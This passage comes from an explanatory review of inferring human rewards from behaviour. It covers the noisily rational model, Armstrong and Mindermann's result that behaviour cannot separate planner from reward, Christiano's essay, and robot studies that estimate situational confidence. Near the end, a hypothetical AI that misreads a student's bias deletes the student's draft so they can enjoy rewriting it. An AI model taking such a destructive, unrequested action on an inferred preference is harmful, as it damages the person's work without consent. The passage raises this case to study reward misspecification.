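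They also extend these guarantees to experts who do not fit the model, for example because the learner assumes the wrong β, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. A slightly imperfect expert therefore adds only a small error, which supports Hong and colleagues' view. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose learner sees one environment and sets no limit on the reward. Here, the limit on the weights prevents a hidden bonus from becoming arbitrarily large, and varied environments can reveal it. But a person with a strong systematic bias may fall far short of optimal behaviour, and the guarantee is then weak. The guarantee also requires that the known features can express the whole reward, so it does not cover representation error.

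The main experiments tested how many demonstrations the learner needs, using simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly. In one test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. After 20 demonstrations, a version of the learner that skipped the first phase did as well as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding.

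Another test used ten quite different environments, and the learners then acted in 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for the version that skipped the first phase, 0.196 for the learner that took the environments in turn, and 0.244 for one that saw a single environment. Seeing several environments reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

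## Can the two errors be told apart from behaviour alone?

Ann, Ben and Cara each walk to work by a short route or a long one, and each takes the short route on 75 per cent of days. Ann cares only about length, but her choices are noisy. The short route is worth one point more to her and her β is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the noisily rational formula gives the short route a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−ln 3)) = 0.75. Ben always makes the best choice for himself, but he also dislikes the sun, which makes the short route worse for him on the one day in four that is sunny. Cara cares only about length and always takes the route she believes is shorter. On sunny days she wrongly believes that this is the long route, because she thinks the park closes a gate in hot weather.

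A learner that sees only the lengths of the routes fits all three equally well. If sunny days come at random, each record looks like a series of independent choices with a three-in-four chance of taking the short route. The best fit is a reward gap of one point with a β of ln 3, or any other pair with the same product. This is correct for Ann. For Cara, the learner gets the reward right but mistakes a false belief for noise, which is optimisation error. For Ben, it gets the reward wrong because it cannot express a dislike of sun, which is representation error.

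Adding the weather to the record corrects the error about Ben but creates a new one about Cara. Both avoid the short route on every sunny day, so the learner infers that both dislike the sun. A navigation app that used these rewards would rightly send Ben the long way on sunny days, but would also send Cara that way for no reason. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns of a related problem, in which a reward learned from an incomplete record also reflects the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A policy contains too little information to prevent this. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent numbers, while the reward, beliefs and discount factor behind it consist of more than 200 by Rawat and Rust's count.

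### Repeating the day and correcting the belief

An observer who can run experiments can tell the three apart. One test is to offer each person the same choice twice under identical conditions. Ben and Cara always choose the same option both times, while Ann does so with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent. The chance that Ann is consistent across ten such pairs is below 1 per cent.

Watching people repeatedly reveals noise in their choices, but it can't distinguish a feature missing from the model of Ben's reward from Cara's bias. To tell these apart, the observer can show everyone a map with the true route lengths and the park's opening hours. Cara then takes the short route every day, while Ben still avoids the sun.

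| What the observer measures | Ann (noisy) | Ben (dislikes sun) | Cara (false belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on the short route | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement on two identical days | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Sunny days on the short route | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Days on the short route after seeing the map | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The repeat test works only if the days match, including in ways the observer may not know about. On two days picked at random, Ben also makes the same choice only 62.5 per cent of the time, because the sun may shine on one and not the other. Asking twice on the same morning keeps the weather the same, but Ann may then remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make her look consistent. The map test works only if the observer guesses which belief is false and Cara trusts the correction.

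The map test also assumes that a map changes what people believe but not what they want. A fourth walker, Dev, might dislike the sun as Ben does but stop minding it once someone shows him a map. He would behave exactly like Cara before and after seeing the map, so her behaviour fits either explanation: the map changed what she believed, or it changed what she wanted. Most people would call the second explanation absurd, but they would be relying on a view of what people are like, not on her behaviour.

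### Any reward fits any behaviour

The tie between Cara and Dev is a case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, false beliefs and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so more observation would add nothing. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy already covers what the person would do after seeing a map.

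Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce π only if some reward leads it to return π. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, and rules out only those planners that could never produce that behaviour.

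This is much worse than the ambiguity that remains when the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a noisily rational person's behaviour leaves only the bonus h described earlier undetermined. Watching the person in other environments can reduce that ambiguity, but it cannot help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can match the person's behaviour in every environment.

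Armstrong and Mindermann also put the problem in terms of probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

To calculate how strongly some behaviour supports a reward, the learner sums over all planners, weighting each by P(p), the probability it assigned to that planner before seeing any behaviour. This need for a prior has been compared to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

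The ambiguity can lead to large regret. A policy's regret under a given reward is the value of the best policy under that reward minus the value of the policy itself. If all rewards between −1 and 1 are possible, every policy has, under some reward, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

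1. Take any reward R and its negative, −R. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy under −R is the worst one under R.
2. The regret of π under R is the best value minus the value of π. Its regret under −R is the value of π minus the worst value, with both values measured under R.
3. These two regrets add up to the best value minus the worst, so at least one of them is at least half of that difference.
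4. Choose the R for which the difference is largest. No policy can have a regret greater than this difference under any reward.

For a single walk with two routes, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when a program recommends a route worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A program that always recommends the same route risks that regret, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. Without an assumption about the planner, even years of observing the walker cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than tossing a coin.

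A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, thought this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved and considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Dev seems absurd partly because his story is complicated. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule that philosophers call Occam's razor, and a learner could use the same rule to choose among compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object. They found three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and are almost as simple as a compatible pair can be. For Cara, the pairs are:

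- A reward of zero for everything, and a planner that returns Cara's actual policy whatever the reward. She wants nothing and simply walks as she walks.
- A reward of 1 for whatever Cara does in each state and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- The negative of that reward, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and always makes the worst choice.

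The argument that these pairs are simple starts with the shortest program that prints a compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply p to R makes the program print the policy instead, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the added instructions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most 1,000,200 bits.

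This doesn't yet show that a learner would choose a degenerate pair. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every additional bit, so an explanation that is 200 bits longer is 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. If the intended pair, meaning the one a sensible person would accept, were also the shortest, it could still be far more probable than the degenerate pairs. They would have to contain its program, or something at least as long, plus their own instructions.

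Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be well above the minimum complexity. They conjecture that it is and give three reasons. The first is that the intended pair contains a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. The intended pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the first two, Cara has no regret, and under the third she makes the worst choice at every step.

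The second reason is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order in which questions are asked, so choosing one judgement requires information that the policy doesn't contain. The third is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from how they behave, and have not found one.

None of these reasons is conclusive. Detail about biases makes the intended pair long, but the policy is long too, and the detail adds little length if the shortest way to generate the policy already includes it. The long search is also weak evidence, since physicists have not found a complete theory either. One could similarly explain all of history in physics with no initial conditions and a single law that lists every event. That explanation is only slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few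 people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The NIPS reviewer called a formal version of the conjecture in the submitted paper a strong assumption without a justification, but found the authors' explanation convincing after reading their response.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the reversed reward doesn't need the conjecture. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the policy p(R) because the two minus signs cancel. If the intended explanation of Cara is that she wants a short walk and has a false belief about a gate, the reversed explanation is that she wants the longest possible walk and plans so badly that she usually gets a short one. The two explanations differ by a couple of instructions, and the intended one is not necessarily the shorter program. An engineer might write the same planner as a search for the most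 minutes saved or for the fewest minutes lost, and that choice determines whether the program for a person who likes saving time is longer or shorter than the program for a person who likes losing it.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages, since a designer could invent one in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a very long program. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Their result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which converting any compatible pair to each of the degenerate and reversed pairs adds at most c bits, where c is intuitively small.

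Ordinary programming languages probably meet this condition, because finding the best action takes a short loop and reversing a sign takes one character. But the condition only limits how far the degenerate pairs can be above the minimum complexity. If c is 1,000 and the intended pair is 500 bits above the minimum, the intended pair also counts as one of the simplest, so the result favours neither. A language with a large built-in library of human psychology might make the intended pair the shortest of all. The library's writer would then have decided what counts as a mistake, so that assumption would be in the language instead of the prior.

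Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising running time as well as length doesn't exclude the degenerate pair whose planner ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner looks slower, since it has to compute Cara's policy once for every action it compares, but they show that it can avoid this extra work if it receives the reward as a program and can detect the policy inside that program.

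All of these measures apply to the planner and the reward jointly. Limiting the complexity of only one fails, because the first degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners. A designer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can mix degenerate pairs to divide the complexity in any proportion, for example by using the first pair on weekdays and the second at weekends. This reply is weaker than their main result, because the mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement. The reversed pair is a more serious obstacle. Its planner and reward each have nearly the same complexity as the intended ones, so it meets any such requirement that the intended pair meets.

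### Christiano's easy problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes limits on data and computation, and he thinks it remains wide open.

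Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model in machine learning, isn't enough here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a program imitate that person. To do better than the person, the program has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. That depends on the model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't show which model of mistakes is right, since Ben's reward and Cara's false belief predict the same walks.

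Christiano also gives what may be the best reason to believe Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. He describes human decisions as the product of messy, interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The shortest account of a person's behaviour might then describe these processes, with no natural line between wants and mistakes. He suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined. On this view, there may be no true pair among the compatible ones.

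He makes an exception for narrow domains. Someone driving from one place to another behaves nearly rationally, so a simple model of errors is nearly right. He doubts that such a model will work for designing a city or running a company. The exception helps explain how a method can recommend better routes to Google Maps users even though the general problem has no solution. The designers assume that drivers want, roughly, to reach their destinations, and they judge the result by a measure of route quality that they chose.

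One reply to Christiano is to trust easy decisions more than hard ones. If Cara takes the shorter route whenever a sign shows both lengths, but sometimes fails to when she has to add up ten streets in her head, the easy choices are probably the better guide to what she wants. A related reply is to give people more information and time, as with the map, and see what they choose. Both replies are sensible, but they assume that a person's wants show most clearly when thinking is easy, which the table of behaviour can't confirm. A reader's comment under Christiano's essay suggests a more cautious approach, in which the AI protects the person's ability to choose when a preference is unclear, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well.

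### Assumptions that break the tie

Some predictions are the same under either explanation. If the number of sunny days doubles, Ben and Cara will both take the long route twice as often. But if the city plants trees along the short route, Ben will start using it on sunny days while Cara stays away, so a learner that cannot tell them apart cannot predict the effect of the trees. Rawat and Rust cite recent work in economics that identifies classes of predictions that don't depend on which explanation is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines which actions remain possible for an AI system when its behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs and rewards.

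To advise Cara, however, the learner must assume something that her behaviour can't show. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations. This rules out Cara's false belief, so the learner would correctly conclude that Ben dislikes the sun and wrongly conclude the same about her. The opposite approach is to assume that the reward is known, as in the study of tennis players described earlier. If the learner knows that Cara cares only about length, it can infer from her detours what she believes about the gate.

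Economists also fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for staying at home to zero. Rawat and Rust explain that if the learner already knows the discount factor and the person's beliefs, this leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are independent numbers in the policy, so the learner can solve for them. Fixing these rewards removes the ambiguity from the bonus h but doesn't help the learner tell Ben from Cara. If the chosen value is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

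A designer can also specify what form the bias takes and let the learner estimate its strength. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does this for people whose beliefs are wrong because their memory is imperfect. The method assumes a particular kind of memory model and assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works. The paper acknowledges that the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple to describe real people.

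Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative when they concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and no observation can supply them. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share normative assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many a learner would need. In his optimistic case, a few labelled examples are enough, such as a description of anchoring labelled "bias". The learner could then use psychology papers and novels, which before would only have been more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic case, wants and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, so the learner might misclassify the next case, and greater intelligence would not help.

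Comparing what people do with what they say they approve of can also help, as Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's post. If a smoker approves of quitting but keeps smoking, the difference may come from a bias, because the same wants should underlie both the approval and the smoking. That the wants are the same is also an assumption, since someone might approve of quitting only to please the person asking. Martin expects a learner would still need some labels, though perhaps fewer.

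Evidence about how a person reasons internally can distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging her chances by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, a reader could check whether her code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would still have to assume that a variable with a name like "win probability" represents that probability, and a brain has no such names.

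In practice, designers usually restrict the planner. Rohin Shah and colleagues, for example, tried assuming that people are close to noisily rational, or that the learner knows the reward in some tasks. A designer who expects people to be fairly consistent can treat a low fitted β as a warning that the reward class lacks something. If the learner's only feature is length, Ben would correctly trigger this warning, but Ann would trigger it too, even though the learner has already found her reward.

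## Can a robot detect that its list of possible rewards is incomplete?

Robotics researchers have tried to make robots use a low fitted β to detect, while someone is teaching them, that none of their candidate rewards fits.

A robot that only compares its candidate rewards with one another cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Suppose a person steers a robot arm towards a cup, but the robot's list of possible goals contains only two other objects. The movement might have a probability of one in a million if the person wanted the first object and one in a billion if they wanted the second. Bayes' rule compares only these two explanations, so if the robot initially considered them equally likely, it now gives the first a probability of 99.9 per cent, even though both fit the movement very poorly.

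*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the robot infer β together with the reward weights. The paper calls β the robot's situational confidence because it shows how well the known features explain what the person is doing in that situation.

### Inferring the weights and β together

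In their experiments, a robot arm carries a cup to a table, and the robot's reward class has three features: how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how well the arm avoids a laptop. The robot considers 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. For each of the 171 combinations, it uses the noisily rational formula to calculate the probability of the demonstrated path, then updates its belief in that combination. The formula's denominator should cover every possible path, but the researchers approximate it with 1,500 sample paths.

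A smaller example shows how this could distinguish noise from a missing feature. Suppose there are only four paths, which score 0, 1, 2 and 3 points below the best path under one setting of the weights. The best-fitting β makes the model's predicted average shortfall equal to the average the robot observes.

- If the person always takes the best path, the fit pushes β to the highest value allowed.
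- If ten people take the best path and two take the worst, the average shortfall is 0.5 and the best β is about 1.
- If people choose for reasons unrelated to these weights, their average shortfall is likely to be near 1.5, the same as for random choice, and the best β is near 0.

At β = 0, the weights drop out of the formula, so every setting predicts the same behaviour and the robot has no reason to prefer one. If a feature is missing, the robot's belief should therefore be spread evenly over all the weights at the lowest β. Moderate noise should still leave a peak at the right weights, but at a lower β.

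Bobu and colleagues found this pattern in three examples. A perfect, computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave the right weights and the highest β. A person's demonstration of the same task gave the right weights and a somewhat lower β. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the three features, gave a belief that was nearly flat over the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

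The comparison works only if all the candidate weight vectors have the same length. Otherwise the robot could offset any change in β by rescaling the weights, which would make the value of β meaningless. Bobu and colleagues fix the length at 1. β then measures how strongly behaviour depends on the known features, so a careful person who cares only mildly about the laptop can also get a low β. The scale of β still depends on the units of the features, and they suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as low.

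If the most probable β is below this threshold for every setting of the weights, the robot can stop and ask what the person means if they are working on a shared task, or ignore a nudge and carry on if it is working by itself. Alternatively, it can plan for the average of its beliefs about the weights. This requires no explicit threshold, because an input that the robot can explain only with β near 0 barely changes those beliefs.

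### Twelve people and a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real seven-jointed robot arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup of coffee. They told each person what to care about and analysed the demonstrations afterwards.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. The estimate peaked at a β of 100 for a single good demonstration, but at about 1 when all 12 were pooled. Pooling also made the robot more certain of the weights, so the method treated the two poor demonstrations as noise around the right reward. However, a few poor demonstrations can greatly lower β when the robot fits one value to everybody.

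When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot had no feature for that goal. Confidence was low for all the weights after one demonstration and even lower after all 12. In these two tests, the method distinguished noise from a missing feature, as intended.

The robot did less well when the person started from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the body now also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. Other people took a short route that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence when it learned from one of those paths. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, it slightly favoured the laptop explanation, but its confidence stayed fairly low because the demonstrations varied. If everyone had taken the first kind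 of path, the robot would have had no sign that anything was missing, and it might have carried coffee past someone's lap as soon as the laptop was moved.

The opposite failure happened when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was a known feature. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. A single demonstration gave no clear peak, but pooling all 12 recovered the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

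Bobu and colleagues describe the table feature as hard to demonstrate, which makes people's departure from the mathematical optimum an optimisation error. It could equally be called a representation error, because people may have had a different idea of "close to the table" that the robot's feature failed to express. Most people departed from the optimum in the same way, so the departure was not the random noise that β is supposed to measure.

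### Learning from a push

When a person pushes a moving robot to correct it, the robot must respond at once and has no time to check every combination of weights and β. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had already found a shortcut, which estimates β from how efficiently the person pushed.

1. The push changes the robot's planned path, and with it the values of the known features. For example, the cup may end up closer to the table.
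2. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount.
3. It estimates β as k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary.
4. It converts this estimate into a probability that the person meant to correct a known feature. The lower the probability, the less it changes the weights.

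Suppose that pushes have only two dimensions and that only downward movement affects the distance to the table. If someone pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the smallest push with the same effect is 3 units straight down, and the estimate is 2/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. If they push 3 units down and 4 sideways, the estimate is 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. A person who wanted only to lower the cup would be unlikely to waste so much effort, so they probably wanted something else.

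To calibrate the fourth step, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature: the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They then computed β for robots that knew different subsets of these features. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.002). Pushes aimed at unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it. The researchers knew the purpose of each push and labelled it, which gave the robot information that behaviour alone cannot supply.

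Bobu and colleagues tested the complete method with another 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's set of features included the relevant one in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant taught both a robot that estimated β and one that assumed a fixed β and so treated every push as reliable. The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, so everyone had the same true reward.

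When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16), so the extra caution had no clear downside. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046) but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is plausible because the method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, and a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still cannot learn to hold the cup upright.

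### Handing back control

A robot that notices its list is incomplete can then add what is missing. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that a person steers with a keyboard while the robot guesses the person's goal and helps. Many such systems assume the goal is on the robot's list, so when it isn't, they pull the arm towards the wrong place.

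Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate β for each known goal, based on how far, per unit of time, the person's path so far falls short of the best path to that goal. The robot then helps with the most likely goal and weights the person's commands by 1/β, capped at 1. When β is 4, the robot supplies three quarters of the movement, and when β is 1 or below, the person has full control. If β is low for every goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, uses a neural network to learn a new reward from them, and adds it to the list.

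In a simulation, Zurek and colleagues steered the arm along the best path to a goal that the robot did not know. The robot's belief in one of its two known goals quickly rose to nearly 1, for the same reason as in the one-in-a-million example above. A system that relied on this belief would have taken all control away from the person. The values of β stayed low for both goals, so the new method would have left the person in charge. It did the same when the person wanted to pour out the cup, a skill the robot did not have. Once the robot had learned the missing goal or skill, it helped more as its confidence in the new reward rose. Zurek and colleagues report that, in a user study, the method outperformed earlier ones on unknown tasks and still performed well on known ones.

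The method would probably work less well for an unsteady user. Someone whose hand shakes while reaching for a goal already on the robot's list also gets a low β, so the robot would withdraw its help from a person who needs it, and might ask them to demonstrate that goal.

### When a missing feature looks like noise

Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach is that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. This can happen when the robot lacks the feature a person cares about but can still explain the person's behaviour fairly well with the features it has. The mistake is more likely with a larger reward class, which is more likely to contain a wrong reward that happens to fit.

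Suppose a demonstration made for a reason missing from the robot's list has a one-in-ten chance of looking good under any given candidate reward, independently of the others. The chance that at least one candidate explains it is 27 per cent with three candidates and 99.5 per cent with 50, so with 50 the robot will almost never notice that its list is incomplete. More data can help, because the same candidate has to explain all of it. The chance that one of the 50 explains five independent demonstrations is only about 0.05 per cent. But the demonstrations must differ in ways that expose the wrong reward, because five copies of the path that happened to avoid the laptop would be no better than one.

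A neural-network reward has far more than 50 candidates, and Bobu and colleagues tested only simple movements with a few features. Their evidence therefore covers the case where a missing feature is easiest to detect. Widening the reward class to reduce representation error also makes the remaining representation error harder to detect.

The researchers also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a wrong reward class from a wrong behavioural model, so it could not tell Ben's dislike of the sun from Cara's false belief. Deciding which one to fix requires other evidence, such as the person's answer to a question.

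### Asking about neglected features

One β for the whole reward also hides cases in which a person attends to some features and neglects others. Someone who concentrates on holding a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time, although they would hate to spill coffee on it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own rationality parameter:

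P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path and wᵢ is its weight. If the product βᵢwᵢ is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature (wᵢ near 0), or may care but have neglected it while demonstrating (βᵢ near 0). The demonstrations look the same in both cases. A robot that assumes the person paid equal attention to every feature will conclude that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

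Merker and colleagues decide what the robot should ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature that the demonstrator consistently controls should vary less than one they neglect. They estimate how much variation is normal by simulating demonstrators who attend to different sets of features. A language model removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the reward, it assumes a high β for the named feature in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old.

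In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and could request up to five more. It generally learned faster than robots that asked about random features, and came close to one that already knew which features were neglected.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths. The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but small.

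Most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing how to interpret the new demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies those values, because otherwise the robot doesn't know what the person attended to. Participants did not find the task significantly easier with explanations, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

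Some participants also misunderstood the explanation. When the robot named the distance to the laptop, some kept the mug as far away as possible, while others moved it closer than before, to what they considered a safe working distance. People who are given only a feature's name know what to focus on, but not which aspect of it to show the robot.

The study did not test whether a robot can distinguish neglect from indifference by asking a question. The researchers told every participant to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The robot also always named the feature neglected in the earlier demonstrations. Outside the laboratory, a person who doesn't care about the laptop might start avoiding it because the robot's question suggests that they should. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations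 only if it does.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already struggled to show what they want. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two paths and ask which one the person prefers. The robot uses the same diagnosis to choose the paths. It keeps its current estimate of the weights for features that the demonstrations covered well, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. For neglected features, it discards what it inferred and treats the weights as unknown. It then picks the pair of paths it should learn the most from, usually two that differ in a neglected feature. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

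Without the revised starting beliefs, the robot uses its first questions to undo false conclusions from the demonstrations. Across 20 simulated cases, revising the beliefs improved the result by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest improvement in any case was 30.8 per cent.

Telling the simulated person to focus on the neglected feature improved the learned reward at first, but could make it worse later. If the person looks only at the distance to the laptop, the robot can learn from their answers that distance matters, but not how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. As the robot became surer about the laptop feature, it gave that feature more weight, and the other weights shrank because the method limits the combined size of all the weights. With one neglected feature, the quality of the learned reward therefore peaked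 after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

In a test of the method, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without the revised beliefs and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001). They helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more than their separate gains would predict (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

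These results are stronger than those for new demonstrations, but they depend on correctly identifying the neglected feature. The initial demonstrations came from a simulated person who completely ignored one feature, and the researchers told the robot which one. In the simulations where the robot had to work this out itself, it sometimes classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then discarded a good estimate and needed several questions to recover it.

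Both studies by Merker and colleagues also assume that every feature the person cares about is already on the robot's list. Their methods can therefore correct an optimisation error, in which the person neglects a feature on the list, but not a representation error, in which the list lacks a feature. A missing feature could lead the robot to ask the wrong question. Someone who steers a cup of coffee around their own body may pass the laptop at widely varying distances. A robot with a feature for the laptop but none for the body would probably classify the laptop as neglected and ask about it. The person could answer every question about the laptop correctly, and the robot would still not learn that they want to keep the coffee away from their body.

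## Can a learner work out how the person plans?

A learner can normally correct for a bias only if someone specifies the bias first. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner, including its biases, from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether this works. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong bias model, such as hyperbolic discounting, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that acted on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

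### The extra assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot identify both the planner and the reward, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which lets the learner fit one planner to thousands of tasks with different rewards. Shah said in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that he could not define "the same way" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every task is still one planner. In practice, the researchers used a single neural network and relied on such networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

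This does not rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite reward in every task and always plans as badly as possible. To rule it out, the learner must also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the rewards for some of the tasks are known.

### A neural planner

The standard way to compute an optimal policy is value iteration, which starts with a value of zero for every state and applies the equation for Q repeatedly. Each repetition takes one more future step into account. A value iteration network is a neural network whose layers imitate a fixed number of these repetitions, ten in this study. Its weights take the place of the probabilities of moving between grid squares. If training shifts the weights away from the true probabilities, the network can plan like a person who misjudges them.

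The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Because it is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either the planner or the reward to match recorded behaviour.

- To train the planner, the learner holds the rewards fixed and changes the network until its policies match the person's.
- To infer a reward, it holds the network fixed and changes the reward until the network's policy matches the person's.

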